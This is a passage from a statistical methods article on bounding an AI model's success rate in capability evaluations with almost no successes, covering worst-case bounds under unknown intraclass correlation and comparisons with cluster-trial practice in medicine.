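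Bootstrapping the data greatly understates the uncertainty. A bootstrap draws 20 tasks with replacement from the 20 in the evaluation, recalculates the estimate, and repeats this many times to see how much the estimate varies. Suppose the run had two successes, both on the same task. About 36% of the resampled datasets leave that task out and give 0/0. The rest include it at least once, and every copy has the same two successes in ten attempts, so the estimated repeat-success probability is always 1/9. The Fleiss–Cuzick estimates vary only because p̂ does, and the middle 95% of them lie between 0.08 and 0.10. The table above gives a range of 0.01 to 0.97 for the same data. The bootstrap range is so narrow because it can only reuse tasks from the evaluation, and the model solved only one of them.

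Hossain and Chakraborty's software also replaces any lower limit below 0 with 0 and any upper limit above 1 with 1. This keeps the interval within the possible range but can't widen an interval that is too narrow.

Of the better methods, intervals that rank datasets by the Fleiss–Cuzick limits were often the shortest in Shan's simulations. Those that use the Zou–Donner limits did better when both the correlation and the success rate were close to their boundaries, so an evaluator with five or ten successes might reasonably prefer them. With no successes, the choice makes no difference, because a valid interval has to run from 0 to 1.

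### What unlimited tasks would reveal

Apart from the shortage of successes, ten attempts per task might be too few to determine ρ, even with unlimited tasks. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) answers this question for evaluations that draw tasks at random and attempt each the same number of times.

They prove that n attempts per task reveal the first n moments of the mixing distribution, and in general nothing more. The j-th moment, m_j, is the average of p_i^j over the population of tasks. The reason is that a task has exactly c successes with probability

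(number of ways to choose c of n attempts) × p_i^c × (1 − p_i)^(n − c)

which is a polynomial of degree n in p_i. The evaluator observes averages of n + 1 such polynomials, one for each possible count. Any polynomial of degree n or less is a combination of them, so she can work out its average too. Averages of higher powers stay out of reach, however many tasks she adds.

The correlation needs only two moments:

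ρ = (m_2 − m_1²) / (m_1(1 − m_1))

With one attempt per task, an evaluator can estimate only m_1 = p and can't learn anything about ρ. Two attempts per task are enough to learn about ρ, because the share of tasks that the model solves both times estimates m_2. With more attempts, the average of x_i(x_i − 1)/(n(n − 1)) over tasks estimates m_2. Dividing this average by p̂ gives the ratio r that the ANOVA and Fleiss–Cuzick estimators are based on.

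In principle, ten attempts per task are more than enough to estimate the correlation without assuming a shape for the mixing distribution. In practice, an evaluator will have too few tasks with repeat successes. With a success rate of p = 1% and a correlation of ρ = 0.1, about 2% of tasks would have more than one success in ten attempts, so she would need roughly 1,400 tasks to expect 30 with repeat successes. Rerunning the tasks that have already succeeded once would probably be cheaper.

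Singh and Singh's result has an exception for certain patterns of counts in the population, but 20 tasks don't establish such a pattern. If every task in an unlimited supply had zero successes, every moment would be zero, and the only possible explanation would be that the model can't solve any of them. Some other patterns also determine the whole mixing distribution. Singh and Singh also decline to infer a success probability of exactly zero from a count of zero.

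The theorem also doesn't apply if an evaluator cares only about these 20 tasks. Each task then has its own fixed p_i, which she could estimate more precisely with more attempts at that task.

### Predicting what happens with more attempts

Evaluators often want to know what a model could do with more attempts than they gave it, since someone misusing it might try hundreds of times. The relevant quantity is pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts at a randomly chosen task. Pass@k depends on the first k moments, so evaluators can estimate it without further assumptions when k is at most n, but generally not when k is larger, even with unlimited tasks.

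Two populations of tasks can have the same distribution of successes over three attempts but very different chances of failing 100 times in a row. Suppose success rates in one population are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while in another, half the tasks have p_i = 0.2113 and the other half p_i = 0.7887. Both populations have an overall success rate of 50% and ρ = 1/3. With three attempts per task, both give zero, one, two or three successes with probability 1/4 each. The chance that 100 attempts at a task all fail is about 1% in the first population and about one in 40 billion in the second.

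Singh and Singh construct such a pair for 64 attempts per task. Fitted curves for pass@k, including the beta-binomial one, rely on assumptions about the higher moments, which the data don't fully determine. Singh and Singh accept that these forecasts can be useful, but argue that an evaluator should report them as conditional on the statistical model, alongside the range of answers that the data allow. That range can be large. When they reduced public data with 10,000 attempts per task to 16 attempts per task, the highest and lowest chances of failing 1,000 times in a row that fit the data differed by a factor of more than 2,600 in the worst of four cases.

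When an evaluation has very few successes, the missing moments and the missing successes both matter. Singh and Singh give a confidence bound that allows for both, which they describe as deliberately coarse. It uses only the number of tasks without any success. Let a be a lower confidence limit for q_0, the probability that all n attempts at a task fail. Then, for k larger than n, a^(k/n) is a lower confidence limit for the probability that k attempts all fail. To prove this, they write (1 − p_i)^k, where p_i is the success probability of task i, as (1 − p_i)^n raised to the power k/n. Raising to a power greater than 1 is a convex function, so the average of (1 − p_i)^k over tasks is at least q_0^(k/n).

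In the running example, with no successes on any of the 20 tasks, the one-sided 95% limit is a = 0.861. For ten attempts, the upper bound on the chance of solving a task at least once is 1 − 0.861 = 13.9%. For 100 attempts, the lower bound on the chance of failing every time is 0.861^10 = 0.22, so the model might solve up to 78% of tasks at least once.

A higher ρ raises the upper bound on p but lowers this one. The 78% applies if ρ = 0 and every task has a success rate of 1.5%, because each task then gets another 90 chances to succeed. If ρ = 1, every attempt at a task has the same outcome, so the bound stays at 13.9% however many times someone tries. An evaluator who assumes a high ρ to be cautious about the overall success rate may therefore underestimate what persistent users could achieve.

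## How tightly can the success rate be bounded without knowing the correlation?

After 200 failures, ρ could be anything from 0 to 1, but the failures still limit the success rate p. The upper bound of 13.9% quoted so far for 20 tasks came from the case where ρ = 1, but it holds for every possible mixing distribution.

### The worst case for a run without successes

To fail all n attempts at a task, a model has to fail the first one. At a randomly chosen task it does so with probability 1 − p, hence

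P(all n attempts at a task fail) ≤ 1 − p

The formula for the failure probability leads to the same place. For any success probability x between 0 and 1, (1 − x)^n is at most 1 − x, and averaging both sides over the population of tasks gives the inequality. If the evaluator draws K tasks independently, a run has no successes with probability at most (1 − p)^K. This is below 5% whenever p exceeds 1 − 0.05^(1/K), so the 95% upper bound is

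p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/K)

For K = 20, that is 13.9%. The argument about the first attempt doesn't require the attempts at a task to be independent. Even if files left behind by one attempt helped or hindered the next, the bound would still hold for the success rate of a fresh first attempt.

With two or more attempts per task, the two sides are equal only if the model solves each task always or never. The bound is therefore reached if the model always solves 13.9% of tasks and never solves the rest. The number of attempts per task doesn't appear in the formula, so 20 tasks tried once each give the same 13.9% bound as 20 tasks tried ten thousand times each. Without further assumptions, an evaluator needs one failed attempt on each of 59 tasks to show that the success rate is below 5%, and on each of 299 tasks to show that it is below 1%.

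The same inequality applies in software engineering when a safety system passes every test. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) consider n tests of a program that fails on a demand with probability x. If the tests are independent, the program passes all of them with probability (1 − x)^n. If the first result determines the rest, that probability is 1 − x, and the later tests add no evidence. They conclude that assuming independence can make a reliability assessment "extremely optimistic".

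### What counts as one of the K tasks

The proof requires K independent draws from the population the claim is about. If the 20 tasks are variations on five templates, and a model that can solve one variation can solve them all, there are only five independent draws and the bound is 45%. Milletarì and Kundu add that deliberately selected or related tasks may need a different sampling model, and that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

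A simulation study shows how much the choice of unit can matter. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems whose own behaviour determines which data the evaluator sees. To measure how often their procedure would register a stable fault signal when there was no fault, Zhu and Chang simulated a system with 24 components under three levels of demand. After they removed cases with too little data, 54 combinations of component and demand level remained, covering 20 components. None of the 54 combinations gave a false signal.

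Zhu and Chang took the component as their sampling unit. They saw 0 false signals in 20 components, which gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.1391, as in the running example. They also report 0 in 54 for the finer units, with a bound of 0.0540, but only as a description. That bound would be correct if a component's results under different levels of demand were independent. Both bounds are below the tolerance of 0.20 that they fixed in advance, but only the second would have met a tolerance of 0.10.

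The study's main schedule contained 3,456,000 simulated episodes, but Zhu and Chang state that an episode is not an independent statistical unit. Treating episodes as independent would have given a bound very close to zero, even though the claim rests on 20 components.

### If no task is solved more often than q

The worst case depends on tasks that the model always solves. Suppose an evaluator can rule those out because no task in the population has a success probability above some cap q. On the interval from 0 to q, the convex curve (1 − x)^n lies below the straight line joining its endpoints:

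(1 − x)^n ≤ 1 − (x/q) × (1 − (1 − q)^n)

Averaging over tasks replaces x with p. The right-hand side must be at least 0.05^(1/K) for the run to have a probability of at least 5%, and rearranging gives

p ≤ q(1 − 0.05^(1/K)) / (1 − (1 − q)^n)

In the worst-case population, each task's success probability p_i is now either 0 or q. Unlike the uncapped bound, this one assumes that attempts at the same task are independent given p_i.

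In the running example, a cap of 0.5 lowers the bound from 13.9% to 7.0%, and a cap of 0.2 lowers it to 3.1%. A cap of q also limits the correlation ρ to at most q. If no p_i exceeds q, then E[p_i²] is at most qp, so the repeat-success probability is at most q, and ρ is never larger than the repeat-success probability.

Once there is a cap, extra attempts tighten the bound, but only up to a point. With q = 0.2, one attempt at each of the 20 tasks gives an upper bound of 13.9%, ten give 3.1%, and a hundred give 2.8%. The limit is q times the uncapped bound, because enough attempts will almost certainly reveal any task that the model solves one time in five. The remaining uncertainty is about how many such tasks the evaluator did not draw.

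Veterinary surveys use a similar two-level calculation. *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland* calculates sample sizes for a disease that infects 5% of herds and 30% of the animals in an infected herd. Testing nine animals per herd gives at least a 95% chance of finding an infected animal in an infected herd. Each sampled herd then tests positive with probability about 0.05 × 0.95, so 62 herds are enough for a 95% chance of at least one positive. Vets want to know the share of infected herds, which is harder to detect if few animals in each are infected. For an evaluator who wants the average success rate, a high q is the bigger problem, because a few tasks that the model solves reliably can raise the average a lot and still be missed.

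### What could justify a cap

The 200 failures can't establish a cap on p_i below 1, but they do limit how many tasks can have a high success probability. If a share s of tasks has p_i of at least t, a random task produces at least one success in ten attempts with probability at least s(1 − (1 − t)^10), and after 200 failures that probability can't exceed 13.9%. At most 21.4% of tasks can therefore have p_i of 0.1 or more, and at most 14.3% can have 0.3 or more. These are upper limits on the quantiles of the mixing distribution, for which *Exact confidence intervals for the mixing distribution from binomial mixture distribution samples* (2023) develops a general method. Even at t = 1 the limit on the share is 13.9%, so the data can't rule out that about a seventh of tasks would succeed on every attempt.

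A cap could come from how the tasks work. Suppose the test environment crashes in one attempt out of five, whatever the model does. No task can then have a success probability above 0.8, and the bound drops to 11.1%. This cap is well founded, but it tightens the bound only a little, and it wouldn't apply to someone misusing the model on a working computer. A better case would be tasks that depend on an event outside the model's control, such as an exploit that needs two processes to coincide. If even a perfect attempt works one time in five, 0.2 is a reasonable cap for those tasks, provided that each attempt allows only one try.

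The cap has to hold for every task in the population. With q = 0.2, if 1% of tasks exceed the cap and the model always solves them, the bound rises from 3.1% to 3.9%. If 5% do, the bound is 7.0%, the same as for a cap of 0.5 on every task. An argument that only most tasks are hard to solve reliably therefore supports a much weaker bound than one that covers every task.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, find a similar problem in dangerous-capability tests that split a long task into milestones. Their guarantee requires a cap on the agent's chance of success after every possible history, and they show that a cap on the average chance is not enough. In their counterexample, a hidden variable determines whether every attempt in a campaign succeeds, which happens with probability r, or every attempt fails. If r is 10%, the chance of passing two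 milestones in two attempts is also 10%, whereas it would be 1% if successes were independent. They also point out that the tests don't check whether caps measured from prepared starting points apply in deployment.

Results on other benchmarks are mostly evidence against a low cap. *Bank-World* (2026) gives agents 25 banking tasks with eight attempts at each. In one of its two settings, the model labelled Sol passed eight tasks in all eight attempts and never passed five others. If no task had a success probability above 0.5, the expected number of tasks passed in all eight attempts would be at most about 0.1. In the same setting, Gemini passed 19 tasks at least once but none in all eight attempts, so a cap that is clearly false for one model may look plausible for another.

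A cap on per-task success probability that holds for one model may also fail for its successor. In the three-attempt study of game tasks in *CUA-SWE* (2026), a software-engineering benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol solved one of 29 tasks (3.4%) in all three attempts, while GPT-6 Astra solved ten (34.5%). A cap of 0.5 is compatible with Sol's result. If the same cap held for Astra, it would solve ten or more tasks in all three attempts in at most about one in 500 such studies.

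### Bounds for an assumed correlation

An evaluator may have a view on ρ rather than on the highest p_i. The formula for the capped bound still applies if she replaces the cap with the repeat-success probability:

q = p + ρ(1 − p)

Because p now appears on both sides, she has to solve the equation numerically. The result is the largest bound that any mixing distribution with that ρ can give. The proof uses the quadratic in x that equals (1 − x)^n at x = 0 and is tangent to it at x = q. The difference between (1 − x)^n and this quadratic is x(x − q)²/6 multiplied by a third derivative of (1 − x)^n. That derivative is never positive between 0 and 1, so the quadratic lies on or above the curve. The quadratic's average over tasks depends only on E[p_i] and E[p_i²], which p and ρ determine, so no distribution with that p and ρ can have a higher chance that all n attempts fail. A population in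 which every task has a success rate of either 0 or q reaches this maximum.

The table compares this worst shape with the beta-binomial bound and the effective-sample-size rule, for 200 failures on 20 tasks.

| Assumed ρ | Beta-binomial model | Worst shape with this ρ | Effective-sample-size rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.1% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| 0.3 | 3.4% | 4.7% | 5.4% |
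| 0.5 | 5.0% | 7.5% | 7.9% |
| 0.9 | 11.0% | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| 1 | 13.9% | 13.9% | 13.9% |

At ρ = 0.5, the worst-case distribution has the model solving 13.9% of tasks about 54% of the time and never solving the rest. A beta distribution with the same ρ includes many tasks with small but positive success probabilities. Each of these adds little to the average success rate, but relative to that contribution, it is more likely to produce at least one success in ten attempts than a task solved 54% of the time. A run of failures is therefore stronger evidence against such tasks.

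The most favourable shape, more so than the beta, is a population in which the model always solves a few tasks and has the same low success probability on all the others. At ρ = 0.5 its bound is 2.7%. So even if an evaluator knew that ρ was exactly 0.5, the bound could be anything from 2.7% to 7.5%, because it depends on the shape, which can't be determined from 200 failures.

The effective-sample-size rule is at least as cautious as the worst shape at every ρ in this table, so it is a tolerable shortcut here, but this doesn't always hold. With only two tasks, ten attempts at each and ρ = 0.1, the rule gives 24.8%, while the worst shape gives 27.1%. The rule works better when there are many events. *A platform trial design for preventive vaccines against Marburg virus* uses it to plan a trial that randomises groups of contacts, citing an Ebola trial with about 80 people per group and an ICC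 of about 0.05. The plan puts the design effect at about 4, so 600 events count as 150. The usual formula, 1 + 79 × 0.05, gives nearly 5, which leaves about 121. Small roundings in ρ or in the formula therefore directly affect the answer.

### Reporting the correlation at which the claim fails

An evaluator can't tell from the data which row of that table applies. She can instead report her claim's tipping point, the value of ρ at which the bound no longer supports the claim. For the claim that the model's success rate is below 5%, the tipping point is just under 0.5 under the beta-binomial model, 0.32 with no assumption about the distribution's shape, and 0.27 under the effective-sample-size rule.

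| Claimed limit on the success rate | Fails above this ρ (beta-binomial) | Fails above this ρ (any shape) | Repeat-success probability at that point (any shape) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.08 | 0.07 | 8% |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 35% |
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.69 | 72% |
| 15% | never | never | – |

Someone who knows the tasks can best judge the last column, by estimating how often the model would solve a task again if it had solved it once. If the answer is more than about a third of the time, 200 failures on 20 tasks don't support "below 5%" unless the evaluator is willing to defend a particular shape. If the answer is "probably less than that, but perhaps half the time", the claim depends on the shape. A limit of 2% would require near-independence, which is hard to believe of any set of tasks that differ in difficulty.

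This way of reporting lets a reader who believes ρ is 0.2 and one who believes it is 0.6 use the same report and see why they disagree. Averaging over ρ with a prior distribution would give a single bound, but readers would have to accept the prior.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues take a similar approach to reporting their milestone results, but their unknown is how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails. Suppose the agent fails ten times at each of four milestones, and we want 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task is at most 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these results support that bound for a campaign of up to 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted calculation. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, they support it for only ten attempts.

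### Is the worst case wasteful?

The 13.9% bound is what an evaluator would report after trying each task once, so it makes no use of 180 of the 200 attempts. Those repeated attempts surely provide some information. If the mixing distribution is a beta with ρ = 0.3, the bound is far more conservative than she intended. A model with a 13.9% success rate would then fail all 200 attempts with a probability of about four in a million, rather than the 5% the bound allows, and a bound of 3.4% would have been enough.

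Without an assumption about ρ or the cap, though, she can't justify a bound below 13.9%, whatever statistics she uses. Suppose a method gives an upper bound of 10% whenever all 200 attempts fail, and suppose a model always solves 12% of the tasks in the population and never solves the others. A draw of 20 tasks misses every solvable one with probability 0.88^20, or 7.8%. Each time that happens, the 10% bound is wrong, so the error rate exceeds the permitted 5%. The same argument rules out any other bound below 13.9%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state more generally that when a fixed test plan passes only on an all-failure record, that record must be improbable under every unsafe possibility, so the hardest case is the one that makes it most likely.

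In *Bank-World*, in the setting described above, Sol either always or never passed 13 of the 25 tasks, while Gemini never passed six and sometimes passed the other 19. These results suggest that the all-or-nothing extreme is too harsh for many evaluations, and that independence is too lenient for almost any. But both models succeed fairly often, so the results are weak evidence of how success rates are distributed across tasks when successes are very rare.

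A sceptical reviewer might object to dropping the 13.9% on these grounds, and the objection seems right for a headline safety claim, because 13.9% is the only figure that the failures support on their own. The lower figures are just as legitimate if they appear next to the assumption that produces them. An evaluator who finds 13.9% too weak for her decision needs more tasks or a defensible argument about ρ.

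### After one or two successes

If any attempt succeeds, the zero-success formula no longer applies, and the evaluator needs a bound for the average task score. Each task's score is the share of its attempts that succeeded, from 0 to 1. Scores are independent across tasks, and their population mean is p, whatever ρ is.

Norbert Gaffke proposed a bound for such averages in 2005 and conjectured that it was valid. To find an upper bound, his method adds one imaginary task with a perfect score of 1 to the 20 real ones. It then gives the 21 scores random weights, drawn uniformly from all sets of non-negative weights that sum to 1, and computes the weighted average. The upper bound is the 95th percentile of that average over many draws of the weights. *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Vlassis and Thomas proved the conjecture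 in 2026 for any set of independent scores, of any size.

With no successes, the weighted average equals the weight of the imaginary task. This weight exceeds y with probability (1 − y)^20, so the bound is again 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. *Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) gives an exact formula for other cases. If one task has one success in ten attempts and the others have no successes, the average exceeds y with probability (1 − y)^20/0.9 for any y above 0.1. Setting this probability to 5% gives a bound of 14.4%.

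A single success thus raises the bound by half a percentage point. If attempts were independent, it would raise the bound from 1.5% to 2.3%, an increase of more than half. The effect is smaller here because the worst case was already dominated by tasks that the model always solves and the evaluator happened not to draw. Such a task would not produce one success in ten, so the observed success adds only a little to the rate that the unseen tasks might contribute.

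Abraham compared the Gaffke interval with eight published alternatives on data that could take three values, with up to 30 observations. The Gaffke interval was the shortest of those that achieved their nominal coverage. In the least favourable case, the Wald interval covered the true mean only 31% of the time with 30 observations and 6% with five. An evaluator with 20 task scores, nearly all zero, faces similar conditions.

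After one success, a better method could tighten the 14.4% bound by at most half a point, because a sensible method won't report a smaller bound after one success than after none, when the bound is 13.9%. Ming and colleagues prove that Gaffke's test isn't the best possible, since another valid rule is sometimes stricter and never more lenient, but they don't get a generally useful tighter interval from it. Bissias and Learned-Miller (2026), in *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound*, prove that no valid bound that ranks the possible results in the same order as Gaffke's can be tighter. Their proof uses hardest-case populations in which scores take only two values, and ten random attempts can't produce a fixed score such as 0.05 at every task, so some room for improvement may exist.

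A cap also lowers the bound when some attempts succeed. The number of tasks with at least one success gives an exact upper limit on the share of such tasks in the population, which is 21.6% for one task in 20 and 28.3% for two. Substituting this limit for 1 − 0.05^(1/K) in the capped formula gives a valid bound on p, because the formula relates p to the chance of at least one success on a task.

| Successes among the 200 attempts | Independent attempts | No assumption (Gaffke) | No p_i above 0.5 | No p_i above 0.2 |
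|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 13.9% | 7.0% | 3.1% |
| One | 2.3% | 14.4% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Two at one task | 3.1% | 14.9% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Two at different tasks | 3.1% | 14.8% | 14.1% | 6.3% |

The capped bounds ignore how many times the model solved each task, so two successes at one task count the same as one. A first success also changes them more than it changes the Gaffke bound. For a claimed limit of 5%, one solved task lowers the tipping point for ρ, with any shape, from 0.32 to 0.17.

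Only successes can contradict a cap on the per-task success rate. If the model solves one task in all ten attempts, a cap of 0.2 is untenable, and the Gaffke bound rises to 21.6%. One or two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a cap of 0.2, but they don't confirm that it holds for tasks the evaluator hasn't drawn.

The evaluator should choose among these columns before she sees the results. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues warn that a rule designed for all-failure records needs its own calibration if it may also approve a system after a success. If she plans to use the zero-success formula but switches methods when a success appears, she has changed the rule, and the 95% level no longer applies to her procedure.

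## Does a correlation measured on easier tasks carry over to harder ones?

A model that almost always fails one set of tasks usually succeeds fairly often on an easier set, where an evaluator can easily estimate ρ. To use that estimate in the bound for the hard tasks, she has to decide what stays the same as tasks get harder, because for yes-or-no outcomes ρ depends on the success rate as well as on how much the tasks differ. Different reasonable assumptions can turn one estimate into values of ρ that differ more than a hundredfold.

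### Why the correlation depends on the success rate

ρ is the variance of p_i divided by p(1 − p). When p is 40%, tasks can differ widely on both sides of the average. When p is 1%, there is almost no room below the average, so a large variance has to come from a few tasks far above it. If ρ is 0.3 at p = 1%, the standard deviation of p_i is √(0.3 × 0.0099), or 5.4 percentage points, which is more than five times the mean. A beta distribution produces this spread by giving about 87% of tasks a success probability below one in a thousand.

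In many populations, ρ tends to be smaller for rarer outcomes. In a 2019 talk, *In cluster randomised trials with binary outcomes*, Chatfield and Farewell argue that the overall prevalence, its complement and 1/3 all limit the plausible values of ρ. A beta distribution can produce limits like these. If its density stays finite at 0 and 1, both α and β are at least 1. Since α = p(1/ρ − 1), ρ is then at most p/(1 + p) for any p up to one half. This limit is just under 0.01 at p = 1% and exactly 1/3 at p = 50%.

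If an evaluator accepted this limit, she could treat her 200 attempts as nearly independent, and the bound after 200 failures would be about 1.6%. But the limit doesn't hold if many tasks have success probabilities near zero while a few are well within the model's ability.

### One estimate, four values for the hard tasks

Suppose a model succeeds on 40% of attempts at the easier tasks, with ρ = 0.3. The variance of p_i is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.072, and the repeat-success probability is 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.58. The evaluator assumes a 1% success rate on the hard tasks and wants to estimate ρ for them.

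The simplest choice is to keep ρ at 0.3. In the beta-binomial model, α + β then stays at 2.33 while α falls from 0.93 to 0.023. The repeat-success probability drops to 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.31, and the bound after 200 failures is 3.4%.

She could instead keep the correlation constant on the latent scale, here the probit scale. In this model, each attempt has an unobserved score that is the sum of two normally distributed parts, one shared by all attempts at the task and one specific to the attempt. The score has mean 0 and variance 1, and the attempt succeeds if the score exceeds a threshold. Harder tasks have a higher threshold, but their scores have the same spread.

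1. On the easier tasks, both of two attempts succeed with probability 0.4² + 0.072 = 0.232.
2. A success rate of 40% puts the threshold at 0.25. A numerical search shows that two scores both exceed 0.25 with probability 0.232 if their correlation is 0.46. This is the latent-scale correlation.
3. A success rate of 1% puts the threshold at 2.33. With the same correlation of 0.46, both scores exceed it with probability 0.0011.
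4. On the hard tasks, ρ = (0.0011 − 0.01²)/(0.01 × 0.99) = 0.10.

*Intra-class correlation in random-effects models for binary data* (Rodríguez and Elo, 2003) introduces a command for the statistics program Stata that uses fitted probit and logit models to compute measures of association between the actual outcomes.

A ρ of 0.10 gives a bound of 2.1% on the success rate. But the evaluator calculated that ρ for a success rate of 1%. At 2.1%, the same latent correlation gives a ρ of about 0.13. Solving for ρ and the bound together raises the bound to 2.4%. She should make this adjustment whenever the bound is well above the success rate she assumed.

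A constant coefficient of variation (CV) gives a much lower value. The CV is the standard deviation of p_i divided by its mean, and trial statisticians often use it in place of ρ. The definitions give

ρ = CV² × p/(1 − p)

On the easier tasks, CV² is 0.072/0.16 = 0.45. If the CV is the same on the hard tasks, ρ there is 0.45 × 0.01/0.99 = 0.0045, and the bound is 1.5%, the same as for independent attempts. The CV stays constant if every task's success probability shrinks by the same factor, here 40. That could happen if every success on a hard task also required the same lucky event, which happens one time in 40. No hard task could then have a success probability above 2.5%.

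At the opposite extreme, 2.5% of the hard tasks might be as easy as the earlier ones, and the rest impossible for the model. The success rate is again 0.025 × 0.4 = 1%. Impossible tasks never produce a first success, so the repeat-success probability stays at 0.58. With p at 1%, ρ is (0.58 − 0.01)/0.99, which also rounds to 0.58.

The bound follows from the same mixture. If the easier tasks follow a beta distribution, ten attempts at one of them have an 86% chance of producing at least one success. After 200 failures, the probability that ten attempts at a random hard task produce a success can be at most 13.9%. So at most 13.9/0.86 = 16.2% of the hard tasks can come from the easier group, and the success rate can be at most 0.4 × 16.2%, or 6.5%.

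| What stays constant | ρ on the hard tasks | Repeat-success probability | Bound after 200 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation of p_i | 0.005 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Latent (probit) correlation | 0.10 | 11% | 2.1% (2.4% if solved together with ρ) |
| ρ itself | 0.3 | 31% | 3.4% |
| Repeat-success probability | 0.58 | 58% | 6.5% |

The bounds differ by a factor of more than four, although they all come from the same 40% success rate and ρ of 0.3. None of them is an upper limit, because the model could solve the few solvable hard tasks more reliably than the typical easy one. Keeping ρ unchanged is one assumption among several, and it isn't the most cautious.

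The repeat-success column is probably the easiest to judge from knowledge of the tasks. The rate is closer to 58% if one success on a hard task would show that the task was within the model's ability, and closer to 1.5% if it would only show that the model got lucky.

### What happens with rare outcomes in health research

Medical trialists face the same question when they plan a trial with a rare outcome but have a value of ρ from a common one. *Patterns of intra-cluster correlation from primary care research* (2004) estimated ρ for 1,039 variables from 31 studies and found a median of 0.010 and a range of 0 to 0.840. These values are no guide to AI tasks, because the clusters in medical trials are hospitals, villages or doctors' practices, but the way ρ changes with the rate of the outcome is useful evidence.

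The intraclass correlation, ρ, usually falls as the outcome gets rarer. *Intraclass correlation coefficient and outcome prevalence are associated in clustered binary data* (2005) concludes that planners can use an outcome's prevalence to make an informed assumption about ρ. In the British diabetes data, Martin and colleagues found a median ρ of 0.028 for common yes-or-no outcomes derived from clinical measurements. For clinical events such as a first stroke, which affected between 0.3% and 1.1% of patients, the median was 0.003.

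On the latent scale the pattern reversed, with a higher median ICC for the rare events (0.094) than for the measurements (0.037), so the ICC was not constant on either scale. Stroke had an ICC of 0.274 on the latent scale, 27 times the 0.010 on the proportion scale. Martin and colleagues warn that their proportion-scale values may give inaccurate sample sizes for a trial with a very different prevalence.

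Pagel, Prost and colleagues (2011), in *Intracluster correlation coefficients and coefficients of variation for perinatal outcomes*, report a similar gap from five community trials in Bangladesh, India and Malawi. ρ was between 0.0003 and 0.003 for deaths in the first month of life, which followed 1.5% to 5.9% of live births, and between 0.025 and 0.152 for whether a nurse or doctor attended the birth. They attribute the difference partly to how common the outcomes are and partly to behaviour, since women in the same area tend to seek care in similar ways.

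Death and clinic attendance arise in different ways, so this comparison can't show which quantity stays constant. A better test compares one outcome across groups in which it is more or less common. *Intracluster correlation coefficients for neonatal trials* (Jawad, Prevost and Gale, 2026) provides data for this from 417,675 babies admitted to neonatal units in England and Wales. It estimates ρ between babies in the same unit, separately by length of pregnancy. Of the babies born before 28 weeks, 20% died, compared with 0.6% of those born at 32 to 36 weeks.

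The next table uses their estimates for babies born before 28 weeks to predict ρ for babies born later in pregnancy, under three of the transfer assumptions. Those estimates are 0.0189 for death, 0.0062 for severe necrotising enterocolitis (a bowel disease) and 0.0119 for brain injury.

| Outcome and weeks of pregnancy | Rate | Constant CV | Constant latent correlation | Constant ρ | Measured ρ (95% interval) |
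|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, 32–36 | 0.6% | 0.0004 | 0.0020 | 0.0189 | 0.0019 (0.0011–0.0026) |
| Death, 37 or more | 0.3% | 0.0003 | 0.0013 | 0.0189 | 0.0026 (0.0018–0.0035) |
| Severe bowel disease, 28–31 | 1.3% | 0.0008 | 0.0017 | 0.0062 | 0.0008 (0–0.0027) |
| Brain injury, 32–36 | 1.1% | 0.0005 | 0.0020 | 0.0119 | 0.0016 (0.0009–0.0023) |
| Brain injury, 37 or more | 2.0% | 0.0010 | 0.0031 | 0.0119 | 0.0078 (0.0055–0.0102) |

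Assuming a constant ρ gives predictions that are too high in every row, by a factor of ten for deaths at 32 to 36 weeks. Assuming a constant CV gives a prediction inside the measured interval only for bowel disease. Assuming a constant latent correlation does best, with three of the five predictions inside the interval and the other two too low. The starting values are imprecise (the interval for deaths before 28 weeks runs from 0.0081 to 0.0297), so small differences between the columns mean little.

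The largest miss, for brain injury in babies born at term, probably arose because Jawad and colleagues used a broader definition for premature babies, which also counts a form of damage to the brain's white matter. A rule for adjusting ρ to a new rate can't be expected to work when the definition of the outcome also changes. Another of their outcomes, death or chronic lung disease, reversed the usual pattern, with a ρ of 0.0108 where 76% of babies had it and 0.0195 where 20% did. They suggest that the lung disease may vary more between units because its definition depends partly on treatment decisions. They advise trialists to use the ρ for the group closest to their own and to consider its upper confidence limit.

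Some rare outcomes cluster strongly. Haddad, Sousa and colleagues (2012), in *Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance*, analysed 9,555 women with severe complications of pregnancy in 27 hospitals. The ρ for maternal death, which occurred in 1.5% of cases, was 0.018, but it was 0.352 for delays in care because a health service was hard to reach, which affected 2.4%. Public health insurance covered the hospital admission of 98.9% of the women, with a ρ of 0.508. An outcome and its opposite have the same ρ, so the 1.1% without public cover were just as clustered, presumably because a few hospitals admitted most of them.

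Evaluators should worry about this pattern when a model almost always fails. The 1% of attempts that succeed could come from a few tasks that suit the model, just as the women without public cover probably came from a few hospitals. A rule that derives ρ from the success rate alone would have been far off for both Brazilian examples.

Pagel and colleagues also show that estimates of the CV are unreliable for rare outcomes. They simulated independent births, so the true CV was zero. With 32 clusters of 400 births and a maternal death rate of 0.3%, a quarter of the simulated trials gave an estimated CV above 0.37. For deaths in the first month of life, at a rate of 4%, a quarter gave an estimate above 0.09. In the real data from one of the trials in Malawi, with 42 maternal deaths among 12,499 births, two estimation methods gave ρ values of 0.0003 and 0.003. They recommend treating any single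 estimate for a rare outcome with caution and using a range of values when planning a trial.

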